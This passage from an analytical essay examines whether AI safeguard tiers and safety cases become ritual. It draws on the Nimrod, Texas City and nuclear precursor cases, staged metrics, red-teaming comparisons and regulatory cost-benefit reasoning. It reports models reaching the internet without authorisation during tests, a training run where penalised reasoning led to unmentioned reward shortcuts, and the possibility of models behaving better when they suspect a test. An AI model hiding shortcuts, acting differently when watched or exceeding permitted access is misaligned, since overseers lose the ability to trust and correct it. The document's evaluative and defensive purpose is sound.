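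People at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, could have corrected most of these errors. Haddon-Cave reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that none of the base's staff helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review called a missed wake-up call.

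Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document what they thought they already knew. But much of the 30-year record came from before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, before the heavy use of the late 1990s, and when the aircraft were younger, so it was poor evidence about the risk in 2006.

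The case fits the critics' account closely, except that the Nimrod had plenty of feedback. Maintenance crews knew about the leaks, and the ruptured duct was a clear warning, but the people writing the safety case did not use this information. Similarly, collecting outcome data for AI tiers would not help if the data never reached anyone who could change the tier. BAE's concealment also went beyond the innocent drift that the critics describe. Budget cuts made matters worse by shifting the ministry's attention from safety to costs.

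A single disaster cannot show how common ritual is. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) warn against drawing general conclusions from accidents, because investigators have already filtered the evidence and each accident can be explained in too many ways. They also found that twenty years of academic discussion had produced almost no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. This is a serious gap for people who rely on safety cases, and it also means critics don't know what share of safety cases are ritual.

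Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and having front-line staff help write them. The new name did not last, at least in the Military Aviation Authority's manual. The Authority also admits there that safety cases were still all too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting it.

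### Procedure and substance in AI reviews

The Nimrod inquiry found that auditors had checked the wrong thing, and an earlier inquiry had heard a similar complaint. At the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

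Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedural commitments is an audit of this limited kind. Anthropic says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company published its Risk Reports on time and shared them with at least 200 employees without assessing whether the safeguards would stop anyone.

This is still worth doing, because a company that ignores its own procedures cannot claim any benefit from them. One of the commitments also concerns the safeguards themselves, since Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to report any departures. A thorough reviewer could therefore compare the reports with the running system. But this would not have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms, which the February report did not mention.

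Anthropic's staff have better ways to raise doubts than the Nimrod's crews did. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. An employee who thinks the company has followed the policy but the safeguards don't work has no breach to report, but can object when Anthropic asks for internal feedback on a draft Risk Report. That feedback goes to the chief executive with the draft. External reviewers also examine the reasoning in Risk Reports, though the policy guarantees external review only in some circumstances.

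Outsiders who compare AI companies often have to judge documents too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% for its May 2025 policy, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers, from SaferAI, say they scored written commitments and did not assess whether these were well designed or whether companies kept them. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

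A better score is therefore not evidence of less harm. A company at the median could triple its score to 54% by copying the strongest provisions from its competitors' frameworks, without changing any safeguards. Stelling and colleagues think that closing this gap could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. Nobody has tested that assumption, and they give an example that counts against it. xAI had committed to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

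The ranking also changes when evaluators look beyond the frameworks. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. But AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

SaferAI's evaluation is more useful for finding promises that no evidence could prove broken. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. If a company only promises to consider a pause, outsiders cannot easily show that it didn't consider one. California law may unintentionally encourage such wording, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make promises that are easy to keep.

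### Red-teaming since 2024

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues had already raised the concern that red-teaming can become a ritual. They reviewed how companies and researchers used the term and found little agreement on what red-teaming was for, what system the testers should attack or what should happen after they found a problem. They thought it could be valuable, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

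Some developers and researchers have since tied red-teaming to decisions more closely. Clymer and colleagues' method uses the time testers need to defeat the safeguards in estimating risk, and requires the developer to act if the estimate approaches a limit. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate for cyberattack jailbreaks next to its predecessor's. Anthropic set a goal for its own red team to find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined. Unlike a promise to test extensively, this is a goal the company can fail to meet.

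The criticism still applies to what happens after the tests. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have kept Astra off the market. Beating outside testers would show that Anthropic's red team is good at its job, but it would not show how many jailbreaks are too many.

### What defenders can say for imperfect tiers

Defenders can reply that a tier with an arbitrary threshold may still force useful work by creating a launch deadline. Anthropic credits its own tiers with driving its staff to build better classifiers. Rae and Provan's view is compatible with this reply, since they accept that safety work can help prevent injuries while also serving other purposes.

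The strength of this reply depends on the work that the tier requires. Dekker and Pitzer cite a study that compared the apparent benefits of various safety practices. Support from senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and employee involvement ranked highest, while written policies, record-keeping and incident investigations were among the lowest. If similar differences exist in AI, a tier that forces a developer to build and test a classifier is easier to defend than one that mostly forces it to write reports. The classifier would also have to do more good than whatever else the staff could have done with their time.

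Counting outcomes can also become a ritual. Dekker and Pitzer describe a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which places that reported fewer incidents had higher death rates. The correlation was −0.82 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). One plausible explanation is that some managers discouraged reports and so lost warnings they needed, though the correlation does not prove that reporting incidents saves lives. If an AI developer rewarded its staff for low counts of detected misuse, they could lower the counts by looking less carefully.

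This weakens the case for treating outcome data as a complete solution, but calibration still has some use. A developer that keeps counting confirmed harm can at least discover that its tier has failed, which it couldn't do by counting only completed reviews.

### A test for ritual

People can check whether a tier system has become ritual without waiting for a catastrophe. A developer can name in advance a result that would change the tier, as it can for a safety case. People can later check whether such a result has ever changed the tier, which catches rules that nobody enforces. The Nimrod's safety case needed this later check, because QinetiQ approved it in breach of existing regulations and standards.

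Recent decisions by AI companies give a mixed picture:

| Result | Named in advance? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold | Yes | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards |
| Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Yes | OpenAI delayed some work and strengthened its protections |
| An OpenAI model breached Hugging Face | No | OpenAI began rewriting its framework |
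| Classifiers were missing on Anthropic's contractor platforms | No | Anthropic raised its assessment of the earlier risk |
| Misuse classifiers were not good enough for Anthropic's newest model | Not publicly | Anthropic delayed the release by six weeks |

Bad news has changed what these companies did, so their tiers are not pure ritual. But the two results they had publicly named in advance, which triggered stronger safeguards, both concerned what a model could do. Neither company had publicly named a result that would show those safeguards to be inadequate, so the claim that they are sufficient has not yet been tested in this way.

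A developer can also defeat the test by changing the threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic's rewording of its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 raises the suspicion that it did this, although there was a reasonable argument for the new wording. A developer could avoid this suspicion by applying the old wording to every model already in training and the new wording only to later ones.

A tier that has never changed is harder to interpret, because its safeguards may be good. If a competent review would find a serious problem one time in five, the chance of 14 clean reviews in a row would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Such a run would therefore suggest that the reviewers were missing problems. At Anthropic's rate of one Risk Report every three to six months, 14 reports would take three and a half to seven years.

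Planting faults, as in the proposed comparison of Tier 2's and Tier 3's checks, gives an answer much sooner. If engineers plant ten gaps in the classifier's coverage and the reviewers find none, then, with 95% confidence, the reviewers detect fewer than 26% of such faults. Their earlier clean reports would then deserve very little weight, however many there were.

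## Measures that stand between compliance and harm

Planting faults shows whether reviewers notice gaps in a safeguard, but not how often attackers find such gaps or what damage the attackers then do. To learn more without waiting for a catastrophe, a developer can use staged metrics, a series of measures that starts with whether the safeguards are in place, continues through tests and precursors, and ends with actual harm. A precursor is an event that could have led to harm but did not, such as a misuse attempt that the developer detected and stopped.

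Staged metrics are a compromise between demanding outcome data and doing without it. Nobody can calibrate the highest AI tiers against catastrophes, but a developer can still revise a tier when an earlier measure turns out badly. This makes sense only if the earlier measures are related to the later ones, and there is little evidence that they are.

### Five stages

For a tier that is meant to stop people from using a chatbot for cyberattacks, the stages might be:

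| Stage | Example of a measure | When data arrive | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place and running | Share of routes into the model that the classifier covers | Minutes to hours | Whether the classifier stops anyone |
| Performance under red-teaming | Hours that testers need to find a serious jailbreak | Days to weeks | Attackers with other methods |
| Precursors in use | Detected attempts, and time to repair a weakness | Days to months | Attempts that nobody detects |
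| Limited harm | Confirmed small attacks with the model's help | Months to years | Harm that nobody traces to the model |
| Catastrophe | Deaths or damage above a set limit | Perhaps never | Whether a count of zero is due to the safeguards |

Checks at the first stage take little effort, but developers can neglect them. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without blocking classifiers for about eleven months. A program could have sent a test request through every listed route once an hour and raised an alarm if the classifier did not respond. That could have exposed the gap on the first day, provided someone had put the contractor platforms on the list.

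Red-teaming results depend on how hard the testers try, since a weak test makes a safeguard look strong. Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its capability tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

Precursors are the first evidence about real users. They are hard to interpret, because a rising count may mean more attackers or better detection. A developer can separate the two by having testers secretly make attempts of their own in live traffic and recording how many the monitors catch. In this invented example, the monitors improve between two quarters:

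| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' attempts caught | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Real attempts caught | 40 | 80 |
| Estimated real attempts | 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80 | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 |
| Estimated real attempts missed | 40 | 20 |

Detected attempts doubled, but the estimated total rose by only a quarter, and the estimated number that went undetected halved. These estimates assume that real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers. If real attackers are more careful, the true number of attempts is higher than estimated.

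Time to repair is useful because a weakness does more damage the longer it stays open. Anthropic's 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards includes an analysis of how well the company responds to new jailbreaks. But the measurement should start when someone first exploits the weakness, not when the developer hears of it. Within 90 minutes of a tip, Anthropic cut off the contractors who had reached Mythos Preview, but they had already had access for about two weeks. A developer that reported only the 90 minutes would leave out more than 99% of the exposure.

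Finding precursors can require a very large search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately switched off their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. The risk was concentrated in that partner's work, so dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny but useless rate. Within about a month of reporting the incidents, Anthropic had changed its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators.

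Data on small harms come closer to measuring what a tier is meant to prevent. But small harms can have different causes from large ones, as the oil industry learned from an explosion in Texas.

### Texas City and the four API tiers

On March 23, 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled while workers were starting up a unit. Hot, flammable liquid flowed through the pressure-relief devices into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and the escaping liquid ignited and exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the accident killed 15 people and injured 180.

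Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, explains that BP and the wider industry had no effective indicators of process safety, which is the prevention of major leaks, fires and explosions, and wrongly relied on personal-injury figures instead. Those figures mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, many of which a refinery can prevent with handrails and gloves while its relief systems remain dangerous.

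In April 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API) adopted Recommended Practice 754, which sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. Keim, who testified about it for API, set out what they cover:

| API tier | What a plant measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | A leak that causes a large fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak |
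| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve has to open |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Inspections are overdue |

Unlike safeguard tiers, these are levels of measurement, and Tier 1 covers the worst outcomes.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, intended its own process-safety metrics to warn of problems that could lead to accidents. To test whether API's lower tiers do so, researchers could check whether plants with more overdue inspections in one year had more releases in the next. This would require Tier 3 and Tier 4 figures from many plants, but API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, treats only Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting and leaves the others for internal use. The CSB criticised the original version for lacking firm reporting requirements for Tiers 3 and 4, and complained that industry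 representatives dominated the committee that wrote it. API has a reasonable defence, since plants with different equipment may need different Tier 4 measures, which would be hard to compare. But keeping the figures internal means that outsiders cannot easily find out whether the early indicators predict accidents.

An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake if it judged its weapons safeguards by how rarely its chatbot gives rude or mildly harmful answers. Such answers are common and easy to count, but different users ask for them and different safeguards stop them.

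### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to estimate how close each event at a nuclear plant came to core damage. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and use a risk model to calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* uses this conditional core damage probability to rank events.

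For example, a reactor might lose its normal cooling water while one of its two backup pumps is under repair. If the other pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and operators then fail to cool the core by other means 1 time in 20, the probability is:

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in 1,000. This event would fall just short of the second threshold.

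Most reported events never reach that calculation. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, records that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, of which the NRC screened out 141 and analysed 24. Over a longer period, 1969 to 2005, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives 262 precursors out of 63,005 events and conditions. Multiplying the number in each band by its lowest and highest probabilities gives the number of core-damage accidents to expect from those events:

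| Chance of core damage, given the event | Events | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.3 to 3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 96 | less than 0.01 |
| *Total* | 262 | about 0.4 to 3.6 |

American nuclear power plants had one such accident in those years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. That fits the total, but it hardly tests the method, because the accident is presumably one of the three events in the top row. Without that row, the expected number of accidents is between about 0.06 and 0.6. So even a programme with decades of data has not confirmed from experience that its probabilities are right. It calculates the chance that a precursor leads to a meltdown, using what engineers know about pumps, valves and operators.

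The programme's other strength is that the regulator defined a bad result in advance. The NRC (1999) had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. The 26 events above 1 in 1,000 average 0.7 a year, so the industry could miss that goal. If a long-term indicator shows a statistically significant adverse trend, the NRC evaluates it, takes regulatory action and reports it to Congress. It had found no such trend by the end of the 2007 fiscal year.

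AI developers lack the risk models to copy the calculation, but they could still rank near misses by how many protections remained. An incident is worse if only the model's own refusals stood between a malicious user and a weapon recipe than if a second classifier and a human reviewer remained. Developers could also pool their data. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the nuclear programme mainly aimed to estimate the risk from all operating plants together rather than from each one. A single AI company may see too few serious near misses to detect a trend, but an industry-wide body might see enough.

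### Anthropic's comparison of red teams

Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system to meet its goal of matching or beating outside testers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company compared the system with the bug bounties, or rewards for finding jailbreaks, that it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

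The system, called Anvil, runs many copies of Claude that attack a guarded model in parallel and adapt to its replies. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's results, compares Anvil with bounty participants on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than the humans in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours to get significant harmful information. In one bounty, people spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours, and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

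Anthropic also sampled both sides' attempts and had Claude sort them into 54 types of strategy. Both sides had found 30 of these, only the humans had found 18, and only Anvil had found six. A developer that cancelled its bounties because Anvil scores higher would no longer detect those 18 types, and real attackers' strategies may resemble the bounty hunters' more than Claude's.

This comparison validates one test against another, so it doesn't show how many people will attack or how much harm they will do. It is good evidence that Anvil is the harsher test of these classifiers, and Anthropic can reasonably use Anvil to find weaknesses before a release. Anvil's success also depends heavily on the model that runs it. When Anthropic left that model's own safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions. An attacker with only a guarded model would probably do much worse than Anvil, but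 one with a strong unguarded model might not.

A second comparison, on cybersecurity, shows how much the definition of success matters. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these because its definition required the guarded model to do every step, and the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work. That rule is sensible for testing one model's safeguards, but all 11 successes would serve a criminal's purpose. Anvil met the strict definition in all 24 combinations and took between half an hour and three and a half hours to find the first weakness in each.

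### From tests to real attacks

A developer that treats an early measure as a warning of catastrophe relies on each stage predicting the next, and the prediction weakens with each step. If each of the five stages had a correlation of 0.7 with the next, and affected later stages only through that next stage, the correlation between the first and the last would be 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The actual correlations are unknown. Even for the railways, Short had to use a ratio of failures to accidents from a different kind of event.

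Anthropic has some evidence on one link, between red-teaming and real use. It concerns a lesser problem than weapons, in which users trick a model into revealing reasoning that Anthropic hides from them. The company can measure how often this works in real traffic, and 智东西 gives its results before and after improvements to the classifiers:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks: share missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
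| Anvil on Opus 5.5: requests until half of its sessions succeed | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Anvil on Fable 5.1: requests until half of its sessions succeed | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Real traffic on Opus 5: success rate of extraction | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Real traffic on Fable 5.1: success rate of extraction | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by different amounts. The share missed in the fixed set fell almost eightyfold, while the success rate in real traffic on Opus 5 fell by little more than half. One likely reason is that developers can train a classifier to block known attacks, but real users try new ones. The effort Anvil needed rose three- to fourfold, which is closer to the change on Opus 5. The 0% for Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If there were only 50, the true success rate could still be about 6%.

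Anthropic acknowledges that it made other improvements over the same period, so it cannot credit the whole fall in real attacks to Anvil. The figures also cover only a few models and one kind of misuse. Still, other developers could run the same check wherever misuse is common enough to measure.

By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute reported earlier that its automated attack had defeated Anthropic's classifiers, which had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. The institute's attack was also the first automated one to succeed against OpenAI's input classifier. The red-teaming showed how well Anthropic's classifiers resisted human testers, but it did not predict how they would fare against an automated attack.

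Outsiders have trouble following safeguard performance over time because developers keep changing what they report. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports how many hours of red-teaming a prototype withstood and a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals for an updated version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports 1,700 hours of red-teaming and compares systems by how often testers found vulnerabilities and how quickly they found the first. It also reports that a new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which mainly shows how little it would inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic's latest results count requests as well as hours. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses what its safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, and includes a section on monitoring after launch. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol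 used the same jailbreaks for both models but covers only two points in time. Developers could fix much of this by running each old test on the new safeguards before retiring the test.

### When the score improves and the behaviour gets worse

A link can also break because a developer applies training pressure to the measure itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

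Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

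| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

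AI safeguards face the same danger. If Anthropic trains its classifiers on the jailbreaks that Anvil finds, they will do better against Anvil later partly because they have adapted to it. A developer therefore needs at least one measure that it never uses for training, such as a bounty with new participants.

Models may also recognise tests and behave better in them, a possibility that Google examines in the Gemini 4 Argon report, together with deliberate underperformance. The effect could be large. Imagine a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and 90% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of tests but only 10% of real conversations, then:

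refusals in tests = 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%

refusals in real use = 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 90% = 90.9%

The model would fail to refuse about three times as many dangerous requests in real use as the tests suggest. A developer can check for this difference by comparing test results with refusals of similar requests in real traffic.

### A provisional tier

Because the links are uncertain, a developer should adopt a tier provisionally and say in advance when it will reconsider. For example, a developer might release a model on January 1 with Tier 3 safeguards against cyberattacks and set the tier to expire on June 30. If the developer has not renewed the tier by then, the model moves to the stricter Tier 4, so the developer cannot keep the weaker safeguards by delaying its review.

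The developer also publishes the conditions that would force an earlier revision and how it will proceed if data are missing. A serious breach means that a real user got past the safeguards and received substantial help with an attack.

| Measure | Trigger for revision | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly test requests through every route | A route lacks a working classifier for a day | Treat the route as uncovered |
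| Monthly red-teaming | Testers find a serious jailbreak in under 100 hours | Treat the test as failed |
| Testers' secret attempts in live traffic | Monitors catch fewer than 60 of 100 | Treat the monitors as having failed |
| Serious breaches | Four or more before the tier expires | Count missing days at three times the expected or observed rate, whichever is higher |

If any trigger is met, the developer has 14 days to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

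The developer expects about two serious breaches in six months, and has to decide how many should trigger a revision. If breaches occur independently, the probabilities are:

| Trigger | False alarm, if the true average is 2 | Detection, if the true average is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 55% |

The lower trigger causes more false alarms but is much more likely to detect a tripling of the rate. A false alarm takes some staff time and causes some inconvenience, so the developer chooses the lower trigger, four.

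By June 30 it has recorded three breaches, but a fault has destroyed 20 of the 181 days of logs. The observed rate is 3 ÷ 161 per day, which is higher than expected. The rule therefore adds:

3 × (3 ÷ 161) × 20 ≈ 1.1

The total is 4.1, so the developer has to revise the tier. Without the rule, the developer would have stayed below the trigger by losing its records. The factor of three is a judgement, and the developer could defend a different one, but it has to choose the factor before it knows which would suit it.

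The developer also has to check whether its early measures predicted the later ones. In March, a new classifier doubled the time red-teamers needed. If breaches did not become rarer afterwards, red-teaming should carry less weight in the next version of the tier. Three breaches are too few to show whether the rate changed, so the developer looks at a more common precursor, detected attempts that get past the first classifier. If the share of detected attempts that do so has not fallen either, the developer has no good reason to keep treating longer red-team times as a sign of lower risk.

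## Requiring safeguards and permitting deployment under uncertainty

People use safeguard tiers to make two decisions. They require a safeguard because a model might be dangerous, and they permit the model's deployment because the safeguard is in place. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two decisions. Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once the model had ASL-3 safeguards and had been through the follow-up assessment.

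Requiring a safeguard and permitting a deployment need different evidence. A regulator can justify requiring a safeguard by showing that the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it imposes, however much risk remains. To justify permitting a deployment, the regulator has to show that this residual risk is low enough. For example, a car with bad brakes should have seat belts, but having them doesn't make it safe enough to drive on the road.

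### A cheap safeguard and an unproven limit

Suppose a model could lead to a disaster that costs $100 billion. Experts put the yearly probability, p, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. That hundredfold range is narrower than the one forecasters gave for a human-caused outbreak. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would remove a share of the risk, r, estimated from tests at between 30% and 90%. The regulator has announced that it will permit the model only if the yearly probability of disaster with the safeguard in place is at most 1 in 10,000.

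loss averted per year = $100 billion × p × r

residual risk = p × (1 − r)

| Yearly probability | Share removed | Loss averted per year | Residual risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | $3 million | 0.7 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | $9 million | 0.1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | $300 million | 70 in 10,000 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | $900 million | 10 in 10,000 | No |

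The safeguard saves more than $2 million in every row, so the regulator can require it without knowing which row is right. But the regulator can't permit deployment on the same evidence, because the developer has not shown that the model meets the risk limit. The residual risk could be a tenth of the limit or 70 times the limit.

A higher probability of disaster strengthens the case for requiring the safeguard but weakens the case for permitting the model. Better tests of the safeguard would not be enough to decide whether to permit the model. Even if they proved that the safeguard removes 90% of the risk, the model would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the probability of disaster without the safeguard was 1 in 1,000 or less. If that probability was 1 in 100, the safeguard would have to remove 99% of the risk.

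The requirement is also less secure than it appears in the table, because it depends on the experts' lowest estimate. If the safeguard removes only 30% of the risk, its cost exceeds its expected benefit once the probability falls below 1 in 15,000, which is only a third below that estimate.

Some economists would object to the limit itself, and more data cannot resolve that disagreement. The remaining expected loss is between $1 million and $700 million a year, so if the model brings $1 billion a year in benefits, it is worth deploying even at the top of that range. A regulator might keep the limit anyway because the people who would die in a disaster are not necessarily the people who profit from the model.

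### When the safeguard costs $50 million

If the safeguard costs $50 million a year instead, it pays for itself only when p × r is at least 1 in 2,000. A safeguard that removes 90% of the risk is worth requiring if the probability of disaster is at least 1 in 1,800, and one that removes 30% is worth requiring if the probability is at least 1 in 600. Both thresholds fall inside the experts' range, so deciding whether to require the safeguard now also requires better evidence.

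If red-teaming narrowed the share removed to between 80% and 90%, the break-even probability would lie between 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 1,600, which is precise enough for any practical purpose. But the regulator would still have to know whether the true probability is above or below break-even, which red-teaming cannot show.

The regulator could average over the range, but the answer would depend heavily on how much weight it gives the extremes. Suppose the safeguard removes 60% of the risk, and the probability of disaster is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the regulator gives the higher figure a 10% chance of being right, the safeguard saves an average of $65 million a year, which is more than it costs. At a 5% chance, it saves $36 million, which is less than it costs. Few experts on catastrophes could justify choosing 10% over 5%.

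In that second case, a study could still be worth paying for. A perfect study would have a 5% chance of revealing the higher probability. The regulator would then require the safeguard, saving $600 million at a cost of $50 million, for a net saving of $550 million. The study is therefore worth up to 5% of that, or $27.5 million, in the first year alone. Real studies are far from perfect and worth less, but a regulator can sensibly require a company to produce evidence about a danger before there is enough evidence to justify requiring an expensive safeguard.

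### Precaution

Regulators faced this problem long before AI, and one of their answers is the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a serious or irreversible threat should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. As a rule about requiring safeguards, it clearly supports the $2 million one but gives little guidance on the $50 million one, because nobody knows whether that one is cost-effective.

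A stricter version requires whoever introduces a technology to show first that it is safe. This rule governs whether the technology may be introduced, and it would keep the model in the example off the market.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strict version of the precautionary principle defeats itself, because restrictions also create risks. If a regulator withholds a model that helps doctors diagnose illness, some patients may die, so the principle would forbid withholding it too. Catastrophes still deserve extra weight, because a regulator can end a delay but cannot undo an epidemic. That weight should not be unlimited, since deaths during the delay are also irreversible.

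Needless restrictions also cost money. Suppose the $2 million safeguard blocks 500,000 legitimate requests a year, and each blocked request wastes $10 of somebody's time. That adds $5 million, so the safeguard costs $7 million in total, which is more than the lowest estimate of what it saves, $3 million.

Developers can make the harm from restrictions hard to see. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had drawn criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. The company then agreed to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Users who don't know about a restriction cannot complain that it was a mistake, so a silent restriction seems less harmful than it is.

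Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to precaution on different grounds. In *AI Snake Oil*, they argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate, and that policymakers should not act on such guesses. They are right that the estimates are weak, but a regulator cannot avoid the problem by refusing to make one. If it declines to require the $2 million safeguard because of its cost, it is acting as if the probability of disaster were below about 1 in 15,000, or below 1 in 45,000 if the safeguard works well, and that assumption has no better support than the experts' range.

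### As far as reasonably practicable

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A court explained this standard in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may leave out a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

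This tilts the decision towards safety. Suppose a regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate once it is more than ten times the benefit. The $50 million safeguard then has to save only $5 million a year. It would fail that test only if it removed less than half of the risk and the probability of disaster was also below 1 in 6,000. The regulator could therefore require the safeguard across nearly all of the range, but only because it had decided in advance to accept some safeguards that cost more than they save.

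This standard alone doesn't determine whether deployment should be permitted. A company could adopt every practicable safeguard and still run an intolerable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore adds upper limits, above which it considers a risk unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. For an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit is 1 in 5,000 per year. The highest residual risk in the example is 35 times that limit.

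A practical objection is that the company usually estimates the costs and benefits itself and has a reason to exaggerate the costs. British inspectors guard against this by first asking whether the company follows established good practice. AI developers have had little time to establish such practice. If they all used the same mediocre classifier, using it might come to count as good practice simply because it was common.

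### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, a public dispute arose over how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that year. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence. Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should hold the evidence of risk to a high standard if they pursue highly committal policies.

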